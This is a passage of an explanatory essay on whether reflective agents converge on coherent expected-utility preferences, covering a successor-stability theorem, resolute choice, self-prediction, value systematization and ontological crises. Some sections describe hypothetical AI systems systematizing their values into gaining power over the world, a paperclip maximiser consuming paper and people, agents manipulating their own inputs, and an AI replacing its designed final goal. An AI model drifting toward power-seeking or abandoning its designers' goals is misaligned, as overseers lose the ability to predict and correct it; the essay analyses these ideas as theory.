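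The same construction rules out any leader who rejects both a change and its opposite. This includes leaders who toss a coin between two different lotteries, since settling on a point between them means rejecting a move towards either one.

Suppose a leader turns down a change d in one scenario and a change e in another, and chance selects the first scenario with probability p and the second otherwise. Choosing a candidate who would make both changes then gives the leader the mixed change pd + (1 − p)e. A stable leader chooses the candidate who behaves as it does, so it turns down the mixed change too. The set of changes it turns down is therefore convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

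The reversed changes also form a convex set, and by the first lemma the two sets have no member in common. By the hyperplane separation theorem, a standard result in geometry, there is then a flat boundary between them. With only three outcomes (nothing, £3,000 and £4,000), we can draw this on paper. Each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes, and each change is an arrow from one point to another. If we slide all the arrows to a common starting point, we can draw a straight line through that point with every turned-down arrow on one side or along it.

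The direction perpendicular to this line gives the utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A lottery's position along this direction is its expected utility. The leader always ends up as far in this direction as the scenario allows, because otherwise it would have turned down an arrow on the wrong side of the line. To show that there is only one such direction, the post constructs a choice in which two different directions would require the leader to pick different lotteries.

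Arrows that lie along the line are ties. A director with u at exactly 0.8 is indifferent within each of the two pairs of grants. In ordinary expected utility theory, she may choose between equally good options however she likes, including the way the retiring director did. A stable leader cannot choose that way, because it would be turning down both a change and its opposite. It has to break ties in a consistent direction. In the post, that direction comes from repeating the separation argument among the tied changes. Each repetition yields another utility function to settle them, until no ties remain.

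This makes a stable leader slightly different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's maximiser. Suppose the leader prefers B to C only as a tie-break. Mixing into C even a tiny chance of something better by the main utility function makes the mixture better than B. No mixture is then exactly as good as B, which violates continuity. The theorem therefore establishes expected utility maximisation with a strict rule for ties, which is not quite coherence in the sense of the four axioms. Exact ties are probably rare enough that the difference doesn't matter much.

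The converse is easier to prove. In each scenario i, a candidate V who acts like an expected utility maximiser does at least as well by its utility function as any rival R. Averaging over the scenarios preserves this:

p₁EU(V₁) + … + pₘEU(Vₘ) ≥ p₁EU(R₁) + … + pₘEU(Rₘ).

If the rival does worse in any scenario that might occur, the maximiser rejects it. If the two candidates tie in every such scenario, the tie-breaking functions settle the choice in the same way, and if those tie too, the candidates lead to identical lotteries. This half of the theorem is close to the familiar point in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* that an agent that wants paperclips has no wish to become one that doesn't. The other half, which derives the utility function from stability, is new.

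### Where unstable leaders end up

The theorem divides leaders into stable and unstable ones. It does not say that the unstable ones become stable.

Suppose Ruth shares both of the retiring director's preferences, while Omar has the opposite ones: he prefers an 80 per cent chance of £4,000 to a certain £3,000, but a 25 per cent chance of £3,000 to a 20 per cent chance of £4,000. The director appoints Omar. When Omar retires, the foundation's offer is again 25 per cent likely, and he wants the 25 per cent chance of £3,000, so he appoints someone like Ruth. She in turn appoints someone like Omar. If each director looks only one appointment ahead, the theatre can alternate between the two types indefinitely without any director maximising expected utility.

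Adding a coherent applicant wouldn't necessarily help. If Zoe gambles in both cases, the retiring director sees no difference between her and Omar, because both give the theatre a 20 per cent chance of £4,000. The director has reason to want a successor who gambles on the foundation's offer, but no reason to care whether that person's other preferences fit together.

The theatre's preferences could also stay incoherent without changing. If the foundation's offer were certain to come, the director would want the certain £3,000 and would appoint Ruth, who has exactly the same conflict. A theatre that made only appointments of this kind would never discover the conflict. The theorem's stability requirement applies to every possible appointment, including many that a given agent may never have to make.

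Satisficers offer more encouragement to those who expect agents to become maximisers. Suppose a treasurer values grants in proportion to their size and accepts any prospect worth at least £700 on average. He has two candidates to replace him. One is a satisficer like him and would take the foundation's £3,000 because it is good enough. Since the chance of an offer is 25 per cent, choosing this candidate is worth £750 on average. The other maximises expected money and would take the gamble, so choosing her is worth £800 on average. Both choices are worth more than £700, so the treasurer approves of both.

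He is therefore reflectively consistent in his satisficing but not reflectively stable. The theatre director was not even reflectively consistent about the foundation's offer, because she preferred Omar to someone who would handle it as she would. A maximiser in the treasurer's job would insist on the £800.

Because of this difference, the job can pass from a satisficer to a maximiser but never back. Suppose that every appointment offers one satisficer and one maximiser, and that satisficers choose between acceptable candidates by tossing a coin. After five appointments, the chance that a satisficer still has the job is one in 32, or about 3 per cent. Stuart Armstrong titled a 2011 post on the subject *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. "Want" would be too strong for this treasurer, who merely doesn't mind if a maximiser succeeds him, but if the opportunity comes up often, a maximiser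 will probably end up with the job anyway.

So there is some pressure towards maximising where unstable leaders sometimes happen to appoint stable ones. Its strength depends on who applies and on how the unstable leaders choose. It would not affect Ruth and Omar.

Even a maximiser can only appoint from the candidates available. If every candidate is a gambler, a cautious director with u at 0.9 must appoint one, and the theatre's values change although she was stable in the theorem's sense. The theorem also assumes that the chance of each scenario is the same whoever gets the job. But the foundation might make better offers to theatres whose directors are known to turn down cautious offers. A maximiser might then prefer a successor unlike herself because he would attract better offers.

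### Agents that care about what they do

The proof requires a finite number of outcomes because the post uses a version of the separation theorem that applies only in finitely many dimensions. This is a minor restriction if the outcomes are grants in whole pounds up to some limit, but it excludes agents with infinitely many possible outcomes.

The proof also requires, less obviously, that any outcome can follow any action. It builds its scenarios by attaching any lottery to any action, as in the June weekend, when one match stood at 40 per cent whatever the deputy did. A commenter on the post objected with the example of someone who enjoys climbing mountains. If "I climb the mountain" is an action, its outcome can't be "I stay at home and the weather is sunny".

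A defender of the theorem can respond to the objection by describing outcomes in one of two ways. If outcomes include the climb, the climber plausibly cares only about outcomes, but some of the scenarios in the proof become impossible. If outcomes are only states of affairs at the end of the day, all the scenarios are possible, but the first assumption is false of anyone who climbs for its own sake, because she would not be indifferent between two ways of reaching the same end state.

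The reply in the discussion was to describe actions at a lower level, as something like signals to the muscles. Reaching for a rock or putting a foot down leads to a climb only in the right surroundings, so the climb counts as a consequence. This seems right for mountains, since most sequences of movements don't get anyone up one. It is less convincing for a dancer, or for a passenger who just wants to move her legs after a long flight. The reply included a concession that the theorem does not hold if an agent insists on caring about its actions directly.

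Wolfgang Schwarz (2022) raises a similar problem in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* for arguments that derive the axioms from sequences of choices. If outcomes include everything an agent cares about, the sequences those arguments require may not be possible. The designer who wanted a trading program to make a profit without lying would have the same problem with the successor theorem. "A profit and no lie told" can't be the result of telling a lie, so if honesty is part of the program's outcomes, some of the appointments in the proof are impossible. The program may still maximise expected utility, but this theorem doesn't show that it has to.

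### Keeping to a plan

The retiring director could also have got what she wanted without Omar by deciding, before she knew whether the foundation would write, to take the gamble if it did. At that point she preferred a 20 per cent chance of £4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of £3,000. When the letter arrived, she would have kept to her decision, whereas if the same letter had come unexpectedly, she would have taken the certain grant.

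The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and then acts on it, even when it would have made a different later decision without the plan. The director keeps both of her preferences and still violates independence, but the preferences no longer conflict. If Ruth inherits the plan with the job and will stick to it, the director has no reason to prefer Omar. She can be content with a successor like herself without being an expected utility maximiser.

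The theorem doesn't cover her because she doesn't meet its first assumption. Her response to the foundation's letter depends on whether she had a plan, which the ordered list of lotteries doesn't include. The theorem also doesn't cover agents who follow Thornley's rule for incomplete preferences, under which an agent avoids anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Two such agents facing identical lists may choose differently because they may have turned down different options earlier.

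Assumptions of this kind are common. Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) also starts from consequentialism, in an argument about decision trees that branch at both choices and chance events. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025) finds a strong form of the assumption in the standard models of games that unfold over time, and in the theories of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage. But someone who doubts that past plans are irrelevant will also doubt the successor theorem's first assumption, and the theorem includes no argument for it.

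The obvious objection to resolute choice is that it requires the director to give up something she now wants out of loyalty to a decision she made in different circumstances. Once the letter has arrived, the 75 per cent chance that it would never come no longer matters. She can have £3,000, which she prefers to the gamble, and keeping to her plan won't improve anything she can still get.

An agent that can't keep to its plans needs another way to get the prospect it wanted at the outset, such as appointing Omar or rewriting itself. When the letter comes, Omar or the rewritten agent takes the gamble, as the resolute director would. An agent that considers the matter beforehand has the same reason to want that result however it comes about.

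*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* suggests that a plan might count as a successor. People seldom choose their own successors, according to the post, just as they seldom run into money pumps. But they do choose thoughts, as when someone settles on a plan, keeps it in mind, and later acts on it together with something new they see or hear. If a plan can encode almost any behaviour, then choosing one is a little like choosing which agent to be later. On this view, the director who resolves to gamble has in effect chosen Omar as her successor.

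The post presents this as a hope and lists several reasons for caution. People don't survey all the consequences before having a thought, and they can care about the thoughts themselves. Thinking also improves their predictions, so it is awkward to treat the chances of later observations as independent of what they think. People also have no list of lotteries to choose from, so they have to work out the odds themselves.

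Resolute choice, like Thornley's rule, requires keeping a record, since the director has to remember what she decided and any successor has to inherit the plan. If she instead starts preferring the gamble whenever the foundation offers it, she needs no such record, and a utility function with u below 0.8 fits both of her choices.

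## Whether predicting oneself makes one's values more consistent

If the theatre director wanted the same things before and after the letter, she would also be easier to predict. That would help her as well as other people, since she has to plan around what she will do later. The need to predict oneself could therefore push an agent toward consistent preferences, even if nobody exploits its inconsistencies and it can neither rewrite itself nor appoint a successor.

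A man who buys the week's food on Sunday has to guess what he will want to cook each evening, and food spoils when he guesses wrong. He can waste less by learning his own tastes better, or by cooking what he bought even when he wants something else. If he fancies a curry on Thursday but there is a trout in the fridge, he eats the trout. After a few months he may have got used to eating fish on Thursdays, so that his forecasts are accurate partly because he has changed to fit them.

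More generally, an agent can reduce the error in its self-model by changing either the prediction or the behaviour. If errors have bad consequences and the behaviour is easy to change, the agent will probably reduce them partly by changing its behaviour.

### Acting so as to know what one is doing

The philosopher J. David Velleman built a theory of human action on this idea in *Practical Reflection* (1989). People usually get true beliefs by fitting their beliefs to the facts, but a person can also make a belief about her next action true by acting on it. Velleman thinks that people want to know what they are doing and why, and that they get this knowledge mainly by waiting to do something until they expect to do it. In one example, someone walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly can't think what he is doing there and stops to work it out.

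On this theory, an intention is a belief. *Velleman on Intention*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, gives his full definition: an intention is an expectation that makes itself come true, that the person has because she wants it to come true, and whose content includes both of these facts. The definition includes the desire to rule out cases like the insomniac who lies awake because he believes he won't sleep. His expectation fulfils itself, but he doesn't intend to stay awake.

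If Velleman is right, people tend to do what makes sense to them, given what they believe about their own motives and habits. A woman who thinks of herself as punctual has the usual reasons to leave on time and a small extra one, because if she were late she would have to explain to herself why she had acted out of character.

Velleman's theory requires people to confidently predict that they will do what they intend to do. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that people often intend things they don't expect to do. A man may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing he tends to forget once he is on his bicycle. Another may intend to move a fallen tree from his drive without believing he is strong enough.

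The reply in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes is based on the use of intentions to coordinate plans, which is central to Bratman's own account. If the cyclist doesn't believe he will stop at the bookshop, he can't sensibly arrange to meet a friend there. Velleman can therefore treat the cyclist's state as a goal and not a settled intention. This seems a reasonable answer about what "intention" means, but it leaves people with many aims that they hold without believing they will act on them, and self-prediction puts less pressure on those aims to be consistent.

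The two philosophers also disagree about why a person's intentions should fit together. Velleman thinks they should because beliefs should, and nobody can correctly expect to be in Leeds and Cardiff at the same moment. Bratman replies that a person can have consistent beliefs and still plan badly. Suppose a runner intends to enter a marathon, knows she must post the form by Friday, and wrongly believes that she has decided to post it. Her beliefs about herself are consistent, but her plan lacks a step it needs. A review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a collection of Bratman's later essays, describes his continuing dispute with philosophers who trace such requirements back to beliefs. Ratoff's *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* (2023) has since reopened the question of whether deciding what to do might be a special kind of theoretical reasoning. Whichever view is right,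 the runner's self-model did not make her plans coherent, even though it was consistent, because it was false.

Velleman wanted to show that self-understanding is an aim built into action, so that anyone who acts is answerable to it. In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) asked why anyone should care about being an agent in that sense. One could instead be a shmagent, which *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* defines as a being that lacks the constitutive features of agency but is otherwise as similar to an agent as possible. On Velleman's theory, a shmagent would have no interest in making sense to itself. Enoch argued that the aims of agency have no authority unless there is a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent.

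Velleman replied that nobody can step outside agency to ask this, because asking for a reason already belongs to the practical point of view. *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* explains that, on his account, the motive of self-understanding is part of that point of view. Enoch answered in 2011 that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a player a reason to care about winning it. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have overestimated the objection, but Leffler thinks new versions of it remain a significant problem.

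Enoch's objection does not affect the psychological claim. If people want to make sense to themselves, their behaviour will tend to fit their self-models whether or not they ought to care. But the shmagent is a problem for anyone who wants the mechanism to cover every reflective agent, and refusing to call it an agent wouldn't make it any more consistent. A programmer could build a system that plans with a self-model and takes whichever action scores highest, giving no weight to whether it had predicted that action.

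### Reading a purpose into one's own past

Velleman's punctual woman already has a picture of herself to live up to. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, guesses at where such pictures come from. Babies have hunger, reflexes and an interest in faces, but little of what adults call values. He hypothesizes that a person later asks, in effect, what a coherent agent would have been trying to do if it had behaved as she has, and then adopts the answer as a goal.

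He calls this the FIAT hypothesis, short for "fictitious imputed adopted telos" (a telos is a purpose). The purpose is fictitious because the earlier behaviour may not have had one. Once she adopts it, she pursues it more deliberately, and the next round of interpretation draws on her new behaviour.

One of his examples is the foot-in-the-door effect. People are much more likely to put a big ugly sign in their front garden if someone has earlier asked them to display a small one with a similar message. On the FIAT account, they notice that they have taken a step for the cause and conclude that it matters to them. Someone who keeps putting money into a failing project may likewise be treating what she has spent as a sign that the project is worthwhile.

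Choosing also seems to change how much people like things. In a standard experiment, first run more than 60 years ago, participants rate some options, choose between pairs of them, and rate them again. Lee and Holyoak (2024) report that the ratings within a pair typically differ more after the choice than before it, an effect they call highly robust. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* describes a related study in which students' social security numbers, which are effectively random, affected how much they would pay for wine. The same person might value a bottle at $10 or at $30, depending on the number. Yet the students' values for different goods were sensible relative to one another. Both findings fit the idea that people start from an arbitrary point and then stay consistent with it, but neither shows that they infer a purpose and adopt it.

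One difficulty Benson-Tilsen acknowledges is that a good deed sometimes makes people feel free to act against the cause afterwards, which is the opposite of the foot-in-the-door effect. Another is that people may act consistently just to impress others, although in that case they should do it less when nobody is watching.

The most serious gap is that the hypothesis does not specify which purpose a person will attribute to her behaviour. Infants pay special attention to snakes, and an adult might conclude from this habit that snakes are dangerous, but she could equally conclude that they are good to eat. Infants also stare at faces, and they do not usually grow up to fear them.

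In the forum discussion of *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, one commenter looked for a case that would count against its hypothesis. In such a case, a person would do something complicated that she wouldn't have predicted of herself and hasn't seen others do, but that serves a goal she plausibly had all along. A first courtship doesn't qualify, because people can copy it from others. Someone replied that even an uncopied courtship might grow out of simpler feelings, such as pleasure in someone's company, from which the person then infers a goal. If the hypothesis can explain even uncopied behavior this way, it is hard to see what would refute it.

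The same commenter described an earlier version from the book *On Intelligence*, in which the cortex makes plans by predicting what the person will do. In this version, other parts of the brain must keep reacting to the predictions. Otherwise the cortex would learn to predict an infant's reflexes and the person would go on acting like a baby, because an agent that cared only about predicting itself would have no reason to change.

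### Networks that predict their own activity

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested whether self-prediction simplifies the thing that does the predicting. They used small neural networks, which turn an input into an answer through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how one layer affects the next. Each network had to classify images or text and also predict the activations in part of its own interior. Training reduced a combined error:

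L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n) Σ(âᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here L_c is the classification error, the aᵢ are the n activations, and the âᵢ are the network's predictions of them. The factors w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks. The activations and the predictions both depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict, the same two options the man with the trout had.

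The researchers measured complexity in two ways. The first was the spread of the weights in the final layer. A narrower spread means more weights are close to zero and have little effect. The second was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which estimates roughly how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. They removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring so that they were comparing networks with the same structure. They trained each variant ten times.

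| Task | Importance of self-prediction (w_s) | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 | Lower on both measures, apart from failed runs | Little changed from a baseline near 100 per cent, apart from failed runs |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.5, 1 or 2 | Lower on both, but only the RLCT fell steadily as w_s rose | No improvement |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 100 or 500 | Lower on both, and lowest at 500 | Slightly better, especially at 500 |

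The failures occurred in the digit task, where the researchers tried hidden layers of 64, 128, 256 and 512 units. Networks with 64 or 128 units and w_s at 20 or 50 did not learn to read digits properly, and their RLCT values were anomalous. Too much emphasis on self-prediction can evidently make an agent worse at its main task.

It is less clear that self-modelling made the networks simpler. One commenter on the team's forum post, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, described how a network could do well at the extra task without any self-knowledge. If it always predicts zero, an activation of 4 adds 16 to the sum of squared errors, while an activation of 0.4 adds only 0.16, so training will shrink the activations. The team replied that their extra task also depends on how activations vary together, but agreed to compare it with a direct penalty on large activations. Another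 commenter suspected that the task merely used up spare capacity, and noted that the paper doesn't report how accurately the networks predicted themselves.

Some of the same researchers ran a follow-up study, *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024). They trained image classifiers to predict their own attention, the numbers that set how much each part of an image counts. Other networks then had to tell real records of this attention from scrambled ones, and they were more accurate when the records came from a network that had learned to predict its own attention. This supports the idea that self-prediction makes a system easier for others to read, but the study did not repeat the complexity measurements. No independent group appears to have replicated the original result, so it is best treated as early work on small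 systems.

These networks were also classifiers and had nothing resembling preferences among outcomes. Even if self-prediction simplifies them, a simple network can store circular preferences just as easily as a consistent ranking.

### A predictable agent with circular preferences

Although the fruit shopper's preferences are circular, she can predict her choices perfectly with a self-model of three entries, one for each pair of fruits, if she always makes the same choice from a given pair. Her preferences may cost her money, but she will foresee each payment, so the need to predict herself gives her no reason to change them.

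It could even give someone else a reason to become like her. Suppose a second shopper has three equally common moods and can't predict which one she'll be in.

| Mood | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | Apple | Pear | Quince |
| Tired | Pear | Quince | Apple |
| Restless | Quince | Apple | Pear |

In any one mood, her ranking is consistent. Over time, she picks the apple over the pear, the pear over the quince, and the quince over the apple, each two times in three. Her best forecast for each pair is the more common choice. If she then always chooses as forecast, she becomes completely predictable, and her preferences become circular, like the first shopper's.

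She could be just as predictable by always ranking the apple first, the pear second and the quince third, but that would take more effort. If all three pairs come up equally often, she would have to change four ninths of her choices to follow this ranking, but only a third to follow the circular pattern.

A ranking does take less room to store than an arbitrary list of choices. Ten fruits make 45 pairs, so recording a choice for each pair takes 45 yes-or-no facts. Ten fruits have only 3,628,800 possible rankings, so 22 such facts are enough to identify any ranking. An agent with a small self-model might therefore do better with a ranking. But some circular habits are even simpler to describe, such as swapping each fruit for the next one in the alphabet, and the last for the first.

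*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a forum post about large language models, defines actions as beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor holds them, such as "I grab that glass of water". It suggests that such predictors might come close to maximising utility if they had enough computing power. But the reason it gives is that they need to avoid being exploited by others, which is the money-pump argument again, so this post also doesn't derive coherence from prediction alone.

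Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis is more favourable to coherence, because under it the shopper looks for a purpose that a coherent agent could have had. She might decide that she loves variety. Her past swaps then fit a utility function, but only in the trivial sense that any behaviour fits one. Adopting the purpose could still change what she does next, since she can get variety without paying for swaps by buying a different fruit each day. If she instead decides that she loves trading, she will keep paying for swaps. Either way, the coherence comes from her assumption that she has a single purpose.

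Without that assumption, self-prediction favours behaving as one has before in the same circumstances, and as one expects to. This can help preserve an agent's preferences, including circular ones, because reforming them makes its past behaviour a worse guide to its future behaviour. But self-prediction doesn't require stable goals. Someone who knew exactly how her preferences would change on her next birthday could predict her own behaviour well without trying to keep the old ones.

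## How a better world model changes values, and whether agents come to share them

An agent's self-model is only part of its world model, and learning about the rest of the world can also change what it wants. A nurse starts work with three rules: she tells patients the truth, keeps their secrets and doesn't leave them in pain. Ten years later, after seeing what happens when colleagues break these rules, she thinks she follows them all because patients do better when she does. One night a dying man asks whether his son has phoned. The son hasn't, and as a new nurse she would have said so, but now she tells the man that his son phoned.

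The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this kind of change value systematization. His forum post *Value systematization* defines it as an agent learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. The nurse's broader value, her patients' welfare, explains her old rules but overrides them when they don't serve her patients.

### Simplicity and conservatism

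Ngo compares this to how scientific beliefs change, as when physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Scientists weigh a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. For values, Ngo thinks an agent weighs simplicity against conservatism, by which he means keeping the values and goals it already has.

His clearest example is utilitarianism, the moral theory on which only welfare matters in itself. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up with one value that covers many of them, which lets them answer questions those intuitions left open. But they have to give up any intuition that doesn't fit, so Ngo thinks the theory mainly attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Someone who merges separate worries about rivers, whales and forests into a general environmentalism gives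 up much less.

A value's simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses. "Doing what God wants" is simple to state for someone whose world model includes a god, but an odd thing to value for someone who doesn't believe in one. A better world model can therefore change an agent's values by making some easier to state and others harder.

Ngo is mainly concerned with AI systems. A system that values curiosity, access to tools and a stock of resources might systematize these into gaining power over the world. One that values obedience and human morality might instead systematize them into doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. He doesn't think agents always systematize their values. People rarely do so with their tastes in food, and he expects early general AI systems to be less inclined to systematize than people are, because human brains have tighter limits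 on size and data and so gain more from simplifying. He acknowledges that the whole idea is very speculative.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI system has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn it just as much reward. If valuing money is simpler, the broader value may disappear. People's values can narrow in a similar way when they start out wanting to do good in general and end up caring mainly about one cause, or when they come to value particular friends more than friendship. The two processes can also work together. If an agent merges all but one of its values into a single broad value, the one left over adds a lot of complexity for its size, and the agent may drop it. So the pull towards simplicity doesn't determine whether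 a given value will become broader, become narrower or disappear.

### Why a conflict between values would need resolving

A commenter on Ngo's post asked why any agent would systematize its values this way. If the nurse values honesty, secrecy and the relief of pain for their own sake, a formula that generates all three is only a convenient summary. She might use it in an emergency, but she would check afterwards that it had served those values. She would replace them with the formula only if she also had a desire for simplicity strong enough to overrule them. The commenter also doubted that neural network training could explain how people systematize their values, since they seem to do it mostly through moral philosophy.

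The commenter's own explanation was that people think about the world at several levels of detail. When a woman who cares about Alice and Bob starts to think about national economies, she will find it useful to ask what makes people in general better off, since that affects Alice and Bob. For an ideal agent, this would remain a means of helping them. But people's values keep changing as they learn, so after years of thinking about economies she may come to care about everyone.

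Ngo accepted that this is probably part of what happens, but he thought a more important reason was that many values don't quite make sense. He compared them to the vague idea, held before Darwin, that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, which was tangled up with people's religious beliefs. When Darwin's theory replaced that idea with a clearer one, people realised that the old one hadn't quite made sense. Similarly, someone with two moral rules may have no procedure for cases where they conflict, and may not know exactly what counts as lying. She can keep the rules and accept these gaps, or simplify the rules and accept that they will change. Ngo thought it reasonable to expect a highly capable mind to find and correct the parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

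The commenter replied that people with conflicting rules hesitate but still choose, so an observer could describe them as adding up two utility functions and acting on the total. Ngo thought this misdescribed people who reject maximising altogether. Such a person may say that it is right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever, that it is wrong to push someone in front of it, and that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. No underlying total produces these three judgements, and she has to do some philosophy to find out what she thinks.

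Even so, she could resolve the conflict without a broader value. Another participant pointed out that she can add an exception each time two rules clash, much as chess players add detail and exceptions to their rules as they improve. Someone else asked why she shouldn't go with whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people constantly do.

Going by feeling could make her choices inconsistent, and the risk of being money-pumped might then give her a reason to reform. Adding exceptions wouldn't cause this problem, because even a long list of them can form a consistent ranking. Ngo argues persuasively that new situations force an agent to extend its values somehow, but the extension has to be simple only if the agent already prefers simplicity or its training favours it.

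### A corridor with one more cell

The nurse still believed in patients, truth and pain when she changed her mind. But sometimes learning makes an agent stop believing in the things its values refer to. The Alignment Forum's entry *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Goals that depended on her old view of life may stop making sense, and she has to rebuild her preferences to suit her new view.

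An ontology is the set of concepts and objects a world model uses to describe the world. The term "ontological crisis" comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). One of the paper's examples is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, its utility function no longer assigns a number to anything in the model. The agent can't plan until it translates the function into the new model's terms.

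De Blanc shows how this might work with a robot in a corridor. The robot believes the corridor is a row of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function assigns 1 to that cell and 0 to the others. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The robot looks for a mapping φ from new cells to the old ones they correspond to, and a mapping back, under which the two models' predictions are as similar as possible. To test a pair of mappings, it translates a new cell into an old one, uses the old model to predict what happens if it moves right, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It does the same for moving left and for translations in the opposite direction, and it also compares what the two models predict it will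 see. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and the robot chooses the mappings with the smallest total.

The mappings can be probabilistic, which matters for the middle cell. In de Blanc's best result, the two cells at each end of the new corridor correspond to the two at that end of the old one. The middle cell has about an even chance of corresponding to either of the old middle cells. To get the new utility of a cell, the robot averages the old utilities using these probabilities:

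U′(x) = Σ φ(y | x) U(y), summing over the old cells y.

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and the other cells get 0, so the robot goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

The fit is not perfect. If the robot is in the middle cell and moves right, the new model predicts with certainty that it will be in the fourth cell. Making the same prediction by way of the old model gives the fourth cell a probability of only 36 per cent and the right end about 50 per cent. Four cells can't hold all the information in five, so any translation loses some of it.

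### What the evidence leaves open

De Blanc remarks that even in this corridor, stretching plausibility a bit, the robot might instead stand one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than it expected. In the old corridor, the right end was also the cell three steps from the left end, and the utility function gave that cell a 1 without specifying which description mattered. In the new corridor, the two descriptions apply to different cells.

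The choice becomes harder if the robot cares about more than one cell. Suppose its old utilities for the cells, from left to right, were 0, 1, 2 and 3. The third column of the table shows the new utilities under de Blanc's mapping. The fourth column shows another reasonable translation, which keeps the utilities evenly spaced.

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility by de Blanc's mapping | Utility with equal steps |
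|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 1 | 0.75 |
| Third | Second or third, about equally likely | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | Third | 2 | 2.25 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the robot can have the second cell for certain or take a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the right end and a 70 per cent chance of the left end. It chooses the second cell if it uses de Blanc's mapping and the gamble if it values every step equally. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 in both cases. In the old corridor, the robot valued every step equally and also considered the second cell a third as good as the right end. It can't do both in the new corridor, and no amount of measuring the corridor would show it which to give up.

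Colthurst (2013) makes a similar objection using a longer line. A robot that distinguishes ten positions and wants to be as far along as possible learns that there are actually a hundred. If it translates each new position into the old one that contains it, its utility function becomes a staircase, with positions 30 to 39 equally good and position 40 suddenly better. The robot would presumably prefer a smooth slope. A commenter replied that de Blanc's mappings are probabilistic and so needn't produce jumps. The commenter is right, as the half-and-half middle cell shows, but the corridor shows that averaging doesn't determine the shape of the slope either.

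Colthurst proposes giving the robot preferences about utility functions, which he calls meta-preferences. It might favour functions that are smooth, symmetrical or easy to compute. It would choose the function it favours most among those whose averages agree with the old utilities. This moves the problem to the choice of meta-preferences. Suppose a robot is cautious about one resource, preferring a guaranteed amount to an even chance of twice as much, and then discovers a second resource. Its old utility function doesn't determine how cautious it should be about the second. Colthurst thinks there is no predetermined right answer, and that designers who don't consider the question may be surprised by what their robot does.

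De Blanc presents his method as an ad hoc first attempt, impractical for large ontologies. His program searched for the best mappings by making small improvements from a random start, and it ended at several local optima. He reports the best result of ten runs. Two copies of a robot that searched this way could begin with the same utility function, make the same discovery and end up with different values.

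An agent can avoid the crisis if its utility function is defined over its own inputs, which stay the same whatever it learns. De Blanc rejects this approach because the agent's builders care about the world outside it, and because the agent might manipulate its inputs. So an agent that cares about the world may start with complete, consistent preferences and lose that coherence when it discovers possibilities they don't rank. It can then restore its coherence in several ways, some of which would change what it does.

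### Whether an agent would give up its final goal

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks that learning could change an agent's goal as well as disturb its wording. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he argues that a generally intelligent system might well change its final goal, the one that all its other goals serve. He opposes what he calls the finality argument, that an agent judges every action by its current final goal and so never chooses to replace it.

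He considers two quick objections to the finality argument and finds both inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes reorient their lives, as when a political activist gives up her cause for her family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left human motives muddled, so she may never have had a single final goal to abandon. The second is that it seems stupid to pursue paperclips to the end of the universe without ever reconsidering. Defenders reply that this is a human reaction, and that a machine might regard such persistence as consistency rather than obstinacy.

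Totschnig bases his argument on the idea that an agent's goals depend on how it understands the world, including what it takes those goals to mean. He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asked what a very powerful paperclip maximiser would do once it had used up all the paper, and everyone who might clip it, to make more paperclips. The example raises the question of whether an object that can't possibly clip paper is still a paperclip. An agent that decides it isn't will stop before it uses up all the paper and people.

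Petersen thought designers might avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. The metre, for example, is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and the second. If some theory behind a specification turns out to be confused, the agent faces the same difficulty as a modern engineer with an old order for a device that runs on phlogiston. She could conclude that the order is impossible to fill, or try to work out what the customer would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry.

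He also argues that an agent's understanding of the world affects whether it regards a goal as valid, and so whether it adopts the goal. When the believer stops believing in God, for example, she drops the goal of serving God rather than reinterpreting it.

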